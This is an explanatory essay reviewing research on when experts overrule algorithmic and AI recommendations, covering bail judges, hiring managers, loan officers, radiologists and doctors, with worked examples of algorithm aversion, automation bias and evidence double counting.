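Demanding an explanation also penalises knowledge that is hard to put into words. In the example, experts are right in 48 disputes where they cannot name a missing fact, and a manager who insists on one will reject their correct judgment in all 48. Nurses described this kind of knowledge to Scientific American. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, sometimes feels uneasy about a patient because of how their skin looks or feels. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse, can see that some patients are doing badly before any lab result or monitor shows it.

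In the passage that Recht quotes, Meehl proposes to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different but can't say why, and to ignore them if they still do worse than the table. This test is strict, but it is fairer than demanding an explanation, because a nurse with a good record would not have to put the feeling into words. The hospital would have to record each warning, and what the nurse would have done, before anyone knew the outcome.

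Treating objections as stubbornness can also hide problems with the tool. Beebe's hospital tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in patients' vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative, and other nurses asked how it would work on different body types and how quickly they had to respond. She says managers had few clear answers, and she felt they saw the nurses as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did. The hospital says only that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

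Statistical rules also lose accuracy as the population changes, according to Recht, who notes that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Suppose the model in the example drops from 90% to 75% accuracy while the expert stays at 80%, and their errors remain independent. The model is then right in only 43% of disputes, so a manager who still sides with it because of last year's test will be wrong more often than right.

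The share of cases in dispute would meanwhile rise from 26% to 35%, so the organisation could notice that something had changed, unless staff had learned to keep their disagreements to themselves. A fall in disagreement is also hard to interpret. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second. The researchers say the radiologists may have learned when the tool was right, or may have started deferring to it.

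### Two more useful questions

A manager who asks "How do you know the AI is wrong?" is assuming there is reason to think it is right, and should be able to say what that reason is. A good answer is the model's recent local record in disputes of the same kind. Without such a record, the manager has no grounds for demanding special proof from the expert, and a second opinion is a better way to settle the matter.

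Even if a model has a good record, the individual case still needs checking. If the scan is blurred or the file lacks the patient's history, the model's results on complete cases are weak evidence about this one. Some outputs can also be checked directly. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if its users have a way to find the other 10%. One method is a consistency check, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs. If an answer fails, the model's record is no longer a reason to follow it, though an answer that passes may still be wrong. Sounding convincing does not count as a check, since AI output, as Cook notes, is plausible by construction.

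A more specific question for the expert is "What information do you have that the model lacks?" This requests private information instead of proof that the AI is wrong, and the right decision depends on the answer.

| The expert's answer | What to do |
|---|---|
| A relevant fact that was missing from the model's input | Add the fact and run the model again. If that is impossible, follow the expert when the fact is strong enough to outweigh the odds, given the harm of each mistake. |
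| The same facts, weighed differently | Follow the model if it has the better record in disputes of this kind, unless the harms are very unequal. |
| A feeling that the expert cannot explain | Make a further check if there is time. Otherwise go by how often such feelings have been right. |
| A goal that the model does not take into account | Let the person responsible for that goal decide. |

The last row covers disagreements that better prediction cannot settle. Rishi Kumar of Matchingfit told Senior Executive about an AI system that recommended giving a project low priority because past data pointed to a poor short-term return. The company's leaders disagreed because a wider strategic change, which the past data did not reflect, depended on the project. The forecast of short-term return may have been accurate, so asking the leaders how they knew the AI was wrong would not have addressed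 their reason for disagreeing.

The expert may also be missing a fact. Stanford Medicine has a tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's records in a chat window. One physician told the hospital that the tool had found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team that included six pathologists reach a diagnosis. A doctor who disagrees with a model should also check which parts of the record its answer relied on.

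Investigating a disagreement further takes time, and the published anecdotes make it seem more reliably worthwhile than it probably is. Sathish Anumula of IBM told Senior Executive about a model that predicted a machine would fail within days. Veteran engineers doubted the prediction, and when the team investigated, it found an early fault that neither the model nor the engineers had fully identified. But managers chose which stories to tell, and they were less likely to choose an investigation that found nothing. An organisation should investigate further only when a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse and another check could realistically change the decision.

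## When experts overrule the model, how often are they right?

People who talk about overruling a model usually remember the times they were right. A fair count must include every override over a long period. Courts, employers and lenders keep records complete enough for this, and they show that the effects of overriding the model range from clear harm to modest gains.

### Bail judges who overruled a risk score

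*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyses 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The city's tool gives each arrested person a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and another for the risk of missing court. It recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for a new arrest (about 16% of cases) and some form of release for everyone else.

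The judge receives the scores in a report that also contains information the tool doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the person is homeless, and any warning from the pretrial services officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes. They can overrule the tool for any reason that bears on misconduct, which here means missing court or being arrested again, but the law does not let them consider anything else.

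The judges overruled the tool in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of the cases where it recommended detention. A simple count of correct decisions favors the lenient overrides, because most defendants commit no misconduct, including most of those the tool rates as high risk. The published rates imply that about 29% of the people released against the tool's advice went on to commit misconduct, so the judges were apparently right about seven times out of ten, but a judge who released some high-risk defendants at random would also have looked right most of the time. The harsh overrides look bad for the same reason: by a very rough estimate from the same figures, only about one in ten of the people detained against the tool's advice would have committed misconduct.

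A second difficulty is that some judges are simply stricter or more lenient than the people who designed the tool. A strict judge may agree with the tool about who is riskier and still overrule it often. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had chosen the 80, starting with the lowest scores:

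effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number

A positive result means the judge made worse choices than the tool. A judge scores zero if they want fewer releases but follow the tool's ranking.

The selective labels problem affects the second rate, since the judge had detained some of the people the tool would have released. The researchers worked around this because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random, so all the judges faced similar defendants. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if everyone were released. They repeated this for defendants below each score to estimate the tool's results at every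 release rate. Without the near-random assignment, they could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the tool.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool. Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the tool. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the plausible range is wide, from about 42% to 97%.

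The override figures suggest how this happens. Suppose a judge frees 100 people the tool would detain and detains 100 it would free. The release rate stays the same, but about 29 of the 100 people freed commit misconduct instead of about 10. The 90% figure means that 90% of judges would have had better results overall without their overrides, not that 90% of overrides were wrong.

The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, so the judges were probably not accepting more missed court dates to prevent serious crime. 95% of judges did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm.

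In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did at least as well as the tool, perhaps because that tool was weaker than the mid-Atlantic city's. An override is more likely to help when the recommendation is weak. Officials in the mid-Atlantic city had built their own tool for local defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a modern machine-learning algorithm.

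### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the tool. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify reliably which ones did, so Angelova and colleagues compared two broader groups. They classed a judge as low-skill if that judge was at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the tool, and everyone else as high-skill. High-skill judges reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, and low-skill judges increased it by 3.5 points.

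Luck does not explain the gap, which largely persisted when the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who appeared one point worse than the tool in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half.

Having been a police officer was the only background characteristic that clearly mattered. Former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference, so a court could not have picked out the high-skill judges from their CVs. High-skill judges overruled the tool about as often as the others and for defendants with similar scores.

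To find out how the two groups differed, the researchers trained an algorithm to imitate each group's decisions from the facts the tool used. The two imitations produced almost identical misconduct rates, so both groups used those facts in much the same way. But high-skill judges did better than their imitation, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from the private information the judges added to those facts.

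Some of the information the low-skill judges added had little to do with risk. They were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state. They were also more willing than the high-skill judges to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

Some judges also released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate did not measurably change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. The researchers found no sign that the extra detentions reduced misconduct among those released.

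In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on cash bail, and less to race. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it is consistent with the court records.

The high-skill judges may also have succeeded because of the release conditions they set. They were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug and alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, and they demanded cash bail less often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, some of these judges' advantage came from helping people after release rather than from choosing better whom to release. Comparing the judges with the tool cannot separate these two effects, because the tool only ranks people by risk. A court that wanted to copy these judges might gain more from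 changing its release conditions than from teaching other judges when to overrule a score.

### Managers who hired against a test

The bail study depended on random assignment, which employers rarely have. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used a different approach at 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone they preferred.

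The test provided useful information. People hired after its introduction stayed in the job about 25% longer. This was important because the firms lost half of their recruits within about 100 days, after several weeks of paid training. While the test was in use, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues say a manager makes an exception by hiring a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. They then calculate:

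exception rate = exceptions made ÷ most exceptions possible

Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and one yellow makes four exceptions, because four greens were passed over for the yellow. The maximum is 18 exceptions, which would result from hiring three yellows and passing over six greens for each. The manager's exception rate is therefore 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average rate the researchers found.

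Among managers hiring at the same location, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only because they knew something good about an applicant that the test missed, those who made more exceptions would be better informed and their recruits would stay longer. The researchers conclude that managers also make exceptions out of bias or error. They found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers, at least in the firms that recorded output per hour.

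The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had turned the job down looks the same as one who preferred the yellow from the start. The firms also did not randomly vary how freely managers could overrule the test, and a manager who made many exceptions may have had unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues adjusted for the mix of applicants and the location, which reduces these problems but cannot rule them out.

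The data also don't show whether managers overrule the model out of bias or honest error. One manager may favour applicants with shared interests, and another may be overconfident about reading people in interviews. Both will hire applicants rated yellow who leave early. An employer would need to know the cause, because better training might help the second manager but not the first.

Finally, the finding applies to managers rather than individual decisions. A manager with a high exception rate may have had good reasons for a few exceptions and poor reasons for the rest. Limiting exceptions could preserve the good ones if managers gave up their weakest ones first.

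### Lenders and bankers

Overrides improved results in a field experiment on loan applications. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had human evaluators work with an algorithm in four conditions. These varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

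Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake, and excessive disagreement made decisions worse. Disagreement helped most when the algorithm's reasons conflicted, as they might if it recommended refusing a loan although most of the factors it highlighted favoured the applicant.

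Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not greatly change how often they disagreed with it, but it made them better at choosing when to disagree. When they overrode the algorithm, they mostly approved good applicants it would have refused, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. The method depends on the reasons being visibly inconsistent when a recommendation is wrong, which may not be true of a language model's reasons.

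*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday lending at a Chinese company that serves small businesses. From 2021 until mid-2023, an AI system made the company's lending decisions on its own. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

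The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of them. On average, the officers lent more than the AI recommended, at lower rates and for longer. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. But the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

These figures are less certain than they look because nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been equally likely to default under the officer's terms or the AI's. A discussion of the paper for ABFER, an Asian network of finance and economics researchers, called this the most troubling assumption. The officers' loans were about 27% larger on average. If larger loans are harder to repay, the AI's smaller loans would have defaulted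 less often, and some or all of the officers' advantage would disappear.

The lending study's average profit gain is also weak evidence that officers judge borrowers better than the AI does, because the study doesn't hold total lending fixed. Chen and colleagues report that differences in the amount lent explain most of the difference in profit. Lending more to borrowers who mostly repay will raise profit even if the officer knows nothing special about them, and the company could have got part of that gain by raising the AI's limits. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each judge's release rate fixed.

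Two other lending studies give some support to human judgement. *Second Opinions* used data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets a person review the algorithm's decision. Among borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, the reviewers' changes to interest rates helped predict default even after accounting for the AI's prediction. Chen and colleagues also describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) with firms that give their customers time to pay. It gave half of these lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation, and their credit risk fell more than the other lenders' did, especially with private clients who had no social media accounts. Public information about such clients is probably scarce, so a lender who knows them has more to add.

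In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. A machine-learning model advised on which loans to fund, and bankers could change the advice before it went out. They changed it substantially, but its average quality stayed the same, so their improvements and mistakes must have roughly cancelled out.

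The bankers' involvement still helped customers. In the second part of the study, customers made provisional investments and then received advice labelled as coming from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. They followed the advice more closely when a banker had been involved, especially for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. Mentioning the AI in the label made no clear difference. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people found advice from a person emotionally reassuring but did not think it was more accurate. That reassurance would make customers just as ready to follow bad advice, so it helps them only if the advice is good.

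### Why it matters who was better to begin with

These studies cover a few workplaces, each with its own model. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

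They looked for human-AI synergy, which means that the person and the AI together beat the better of the two working alone. Because the experiments used different scoring systems, they converted each result to a common measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average. The full formula includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the better of the two averages 80 points on a test and the standard deviation is 10, a g of −0.23 would mean the pair averages 77.7.

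On the measures used in the experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the stronger of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64), so the advice usually helped the person who received it.

The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People classified photographs of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help.

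Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. That may be true, but much of the same pattern could appear even if people recognised wrong advice equally well on every task. The table assumes that people switch to correct advice 40% of the time and reject wrong advice 90% of the time, whatever the task. It covers 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which the person's errors and the model's are independent.

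| Who is better alone | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 800 right | 900 right | 864 right |
| The person | 900 right | 800 right | 914 right |

The person is equally good at telling right advice from wrong in both rows. When the person is better than the model, keeping most of their own answers keeps their score high, and each good switch raises it. When the model is better, they reject many of its correct answers by doing the same. People who keep to their own judgement will therefore seem to work well with weak models and badly with strong ones.

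The bail results fit this pattern, because judges often overruled a fairly accurate tool. The loan experiment by Wang and colleagues is an exception, because the evaluators improved on an already very accurate algorithm. Such exceptions matter more as models improve. Models have advanced a long way since June 2023, so AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, and adding a person tended to do harm on tasks of that kind.

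The overall figure may not apply to every kind of work, because about 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing or making images, the average was slightly positive, at 0.19, though that could be chance. Results did not differ significantly between types of participant, who included doctors, students and people recruited online. Much of the variation between experiments remains unexplained. Other researchers have since re-analysed the data to study the effect of feedback.

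### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Private information does not always make an override useful. Chen and colleagues used loan officers' notes to see which kinds of information went with better decisions. When an officer noted that the borrower's family would support the business, the officer's contribution to profit was about 460 yuan higher per 100,000 yuan lent. One such note said that the borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to help. Explanations of a lawsuit or unusual cash flows had a similar effect. These are specific facts about the borrower's ability to repay, and the AI had no way to ask about them.

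An officer's contribution was about 1,000 yuan lower per 100,000 lent when the borrower came from the same town, even though the officer probably also knew more about that borrower. This suggests that the connection led to favours. The low-skill judges also used information that the tool lacked when they treated a missing telephone number as a reason for detention, but it was a weak predictor of misconduct.

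Wang and colleagues found that general differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but added no value. Disagreement helped when there was a sign that something was wrong with the particular recommendation. This supports the earlier advice to follow a model with the better record when the expert only weighs the same facts differently.

Some harmful overrides have more to do with the expert's working day than with the case. The low-skill judges became harsher after hearing about someone else's crime. Loan officers added less value in the busiest hours, around public holidays, and when they could see on the company's large progress screen that they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. An organisation could check its own records for times when overrides cluster even though the cases are no different.

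Pay also affects overrides. In July 2024 the lender began basing half of each officer's evaluation on how many recent loans had defaulted. Evaluations had not explicitly counted loan quality before. After the change, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and loans to people from the officer's home town did less damage. But officers did worse on loans to borrowers who already owed money elsewhere, which are complex cases where the AI has an advantage. The researchers suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality. The lender made the change for all officers at once, so other events in the second half of the year could have contributed to these results.

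The number of overrides is a poor guide to their quality. In hiring, managers who made more exceptions had worse results, but in the bail court, high-skill and low-skill judges overruled the tool equally often. A limit on overrides would have restrained both groups of judges, including those who were reducing misconduct.

Judging experts by their individual records is fairer but needs a lot of data. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, which was still too few to rate most of them reliably. A hospital department or loan office with a few dozen overrides per person has little chance of identifying its best experts this way. It can learn more by recording the reason for each override and pooling the results across staff, as Chen and colleagues did with the officers' notes, to see which kinds of reasons tend to lead to correct overrides.

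## Why do experts discount the model in some cases and defer to it in others?

Court and lending records show how often experts overrule a model but not much about why. Experiments are better suited to that question because researchers can control the advice, change its apparent source, and ask experts for their own answer first.

Experts in these experiments made two opposite mistakes. **Algorithm aversion** is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm performs as well or better. **Automation bias** is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The same expert can make both mistakes, giving a model too little weight overall but still accepting some of its wrong recommendations.

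### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion are in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, sometimes their own. In one task, they used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw how far off each one was, while others chose without having seen it work. The more accurate the forecasts they chose, the larger their bonus.

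People who had watched the model make predictions were less willing to use it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

People forgive an expert's mistakes more easily than a model's, which is a problem for any model they use for long. A model that is right 90% of the time has an 88% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 cases. An expert who is right 80% of the time will make about four mistakes in those cases, twice as many as the model.

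The participants were not professional forecasters, and the finding concerns people who have seen an algorithm err. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that other researchers have cited the finding as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. In its own experiments, lay people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

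Experiments of this kind usually measure the weight people give to advice as follows:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a forecaster expects 100 sales, an algorithm suggests 140, and the forecaster settles on 110. The forecaster has moved 10 of the 40 units towards the advice, which gives the advice a weight of 25%. The weight would be 0% if the forecaster ignored the advice and 100% if they adopted it.

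The preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own than when they chose between the algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

An expert at work has both professional experience and an answer of their own to defend. Someone who is sure of their own forecasts may discount advice from anybody, so the professionals' behaviour doesn't prove that they disliked algorithms. To distinguish this confidence from a dislike of algorithms, researchers have to offer experts equally good information from a source other than an algorithm.

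### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) compared how doctors responded to an AI prediction and to an equally accurate result from a dipstick, a common urine test. The study included 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics. They read descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection, estimated how likely an infection was, and decided on treatment. The researchers then gave each doctor either the AI prediction or the dipstick result, chosen at random, and asked the same questions again.

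Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to an AI prediction than to a dipstick result that deserved the same weight. If the dipstick result moved a doctor's estimate by 20 percentage points, the AI prediction would move it by about 12.

Roughly a third of the doctors largely ignored the AI, which pulled down the average response. If that third did not change their judgments at all, the other two thirds could have changed theirs almost 90% as much as doctors did with the dipstick. Most of the gap may therefore come from a minority who don't use the tool, but a clinic that saw only the average might try to make all its doctors slightly less sceptical.

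Huang and colleagues used Danish administrative records to compare the doctors who didn't use the AI with those who did. The non-users' clinics had used less technology before the experiment, but the doctors practised and prescribed much like the others, so there is no sign that they were worse doctors.

In the dipstick comparison, some of the 41% may reflect caution about an unfamiliar test, which would fade with use, rather than a reaction to AI itself. Doctors have used dipsticks for years and know roughly how far to trust them, whereas the AI tool was new.

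Doctors who did use the AI misread it in another way, by treating positive and negative results as equally informative. For example, a hypothetical test might detect 90% of infections but also give a positive result for 40% of healthy patients. If a doctor initially puts the chance of infection at 50%, a positive result should raise that estimate to only 69%, while a negative one should cut it to 14%. A doctor who thinks the two results are equally strong will overreact to a positive result and underreact to a negative one, and both errors lead to more antibiotics. In the Danish experiment, the doctors' mistakes with the AI did increase antibiotic prescribing.

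Other doctors have not discounted AI advice. In a randomised study described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty received consultation advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human specialist. They rated the two equally highly and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates.

The two results are compatible. A doctor can read a written consultation and judge whether its advice makes sense for the patient, so its source may matter less. With a bare prediction, people can assess only the source. The comparison also differed, because the faculty were responding to one outside adviser or another, and Logg and colleagues had found that people are more open to an algorithm when the alternative is someone else's judgement rather than their own.

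The doctors may also have accepted too much of both kinds of advice, or too little, so equal adoption does not show that their reliance was appropriate.

### Too little weight on the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how 227 professional radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own reading of chest X-rays. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities. The radiologists read some X-rays on their own, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. For each abnormality, they estimated its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

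The researchers judged these answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's reading would have reached 0.88.

Clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict on average. AI predictions brought no improvement on average, even though the radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's.

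To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. In most of these cases at least two weeks separated the readings. The researchers then fitted a formula for how radiologists revise their estimates. In terms of odds, it is:

odds after seeing the AI = (own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the AI's evidence. The radiologist gives that evidence weight b and their own reading weight d. A perfectly rational radiologist would have b = 1 and d = 1, which means multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds from their own reading. The researchers call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, so the AI gets too little weight relative to the radiologist's own reading, and automation bias when b is larger than d.

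The best-fitting version of the formula had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction is new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The correct odds are then 1.5, or a probability of 60%, but a radiologist with these values of b and d would arrive at only 32%.

Few of these radiologists thought badly of the tool. In a survey at the end, 16% said it was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Before starting, they had read about how well it performed against radiologists and looked at its output for fifty example patients. They still gave it little weight, so improving their opinion of it would probably not have been enough to make them rely on it more.

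### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the AI's help failed to improve accuracy because radiologists treated its prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. Both had examined the same X-ray, so the radiologist had already used much of the AI's evidence. Giving the AI too little weight, their other mistake, cannot explain the failure, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but stops short still ends up closer to the truth than before.

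An invented example shows how this can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Of 1,000 X-rays, 50 show a disease. The radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on 100 of the 1,000, and the AI gives some of the 1,000 a middling score.

| What the radiologist sees | X-rays | With the disease | Middling AI score | Middling score and disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shadow | 100 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| No shadow | 900 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
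| All X-rays | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 12 |

Across all X-rays, a middling AI score raises the chance of disease from 5% to 24%, because most X-rays get a low score. But for a patient with a shadow, the same score should lower the radiologist's estimate from 40% to 25%, because the AI usually gives a high score when the disease is present.

A radiologist who forgets that the AI's score is based on the same shadow will treat the middling score as fresh evidence of disease. Across all X-rays, that score has a likelihood ratio of 6, and applying it in full would raise the estimated chance of disease from 40% to 80%. With the low weight the researchers measured, the estimate rises to about 53%, still more than double the correct figure.

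In this example, the radiologist's reluctance to rely on the AI limits the damage. If a hospital persuaded its radiologists to give the AI full weight without teaching them that its evidence overlaps with theirs, they would do worse in cases like this one and better in cases where the AI had noticed something they hadn't.

In the experiment, radiologists' estimates were on average about 22 percentage points from the specialists' verdict. In a quarter of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment would still be expected to move radiologists the right way without overshooting, and seeing the prediction cut the distance by 9.5 points. In 22% of readings, it would be expected to move them the wrong way, and the distance grew by 4.2 points. In the rest, they were liable to move the right way but too far, and the distance grew by 3.2 points. Across all readings,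 these changes almost exactly cancel out.

The pattern also depended on the AI's confidence. Predictions helped when they showed high confidence that an abnormality was absent and did harm when they fell in the middle of the range. Huang and colleagues found the same double counting among the Danish doctors, who treated the AI's result and a second, redundant one as separate evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude from these results that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. They calculated the best arrangement for one abnormality, airspace opacity (an unusually white area in the lung). Even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful, radiologists would take part in only about half the cases, and in most of those they would do better without the AI.

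The conclusion holds only as long as radiologists keep making these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, it would be best for them to use the AI in many more cases. The radiologists also had only a short time with the tool during the experiment, which gave them little chance to learn. The AI supplied only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to generative AI, which can explain its findings and answer questions.

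### Experts who follow wrong advice

Even a small weight on AI advice can change a decision when the advice is strong. This partly explains why other doctors follow AI when it is wrong, even though radiologists give it so little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 30% and the AI wrongly reports strong evidence for one, with a likelihood ratio of 20. With the weights from the radiology experiment, the radiologist's estimate rises to 51%. A radiologist who acts on anything above 50% will make the same mistake as the AI, despite heavily discounting its advice.

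Bihorac's *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026) describes two experiments in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians bad advice. In the first, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. This is good evidence of automation bias, because the clinicians would have done better without the tool.

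Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran the other experiment in Lahore, Pakistan, with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, three of the six suggestions contained planted errors. One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies that point to myasthenia gravis, a disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case notes.

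Physicians who received some flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received only accurate ones scored 84.9%. If the three accurate suggestions helped both groups equally, the gap on the cases with errors was about 23 percentage points.

The gap between the two groups' scores may reflect both good advice raising one group's scores and bad advice lowering the other's. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate these effects. It also can't show whether the course helped, because every physician took it. It does show that physicians' scores still depended on the quality of the advice after 20 hours of training.

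In both experiments, the clinicians had to detect an error from the case itself. With real patients, they can also see whether the patient gets better or worse, but even that may not be enough. In Viñas, Blanco and Matute (2026), the 223 physicians kept to an AI's wrong classifications even though the patients' outcomes contradicted them.

Dietvorst and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, with people abandoning a good model after watching it err. One possible reason is that errors are easier to see in forecasting than in medicine. If a model predicts that a student will finish near the top of the class and the student finishes near the bottom, the error is obvious. But a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment or deteriorate despite the right one, so a doctor who already believes the AI can blame a bad outcome on chance.

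### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Experts may discount the model because they are confident in their own skill, and researchers have tested parts of this explanation. Logg and colleagues showed that people are less inclined to use an algorithm's estimate when the alternative is their own. Their comparison of professionals with lay people is weaker evidence, because researchers can't assign expertise at random and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

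How much radiologists gain from AI seems to depend on how well they know their own limits. Agarwal and colleagues cite follow-up analyses which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who benefits, while radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. That is a correlation, but it makes sense because knowing when to take advice requires knowing how often one is wrong without it.

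Overconfidence alone can't explain how experts respond to the model, though. When radiologists were already confident that an abnormality was absent, seeing the AI's prediction made their estimates worse. If they had simply been too confident to consider the prediction, it wouldn't have changed their estimates.

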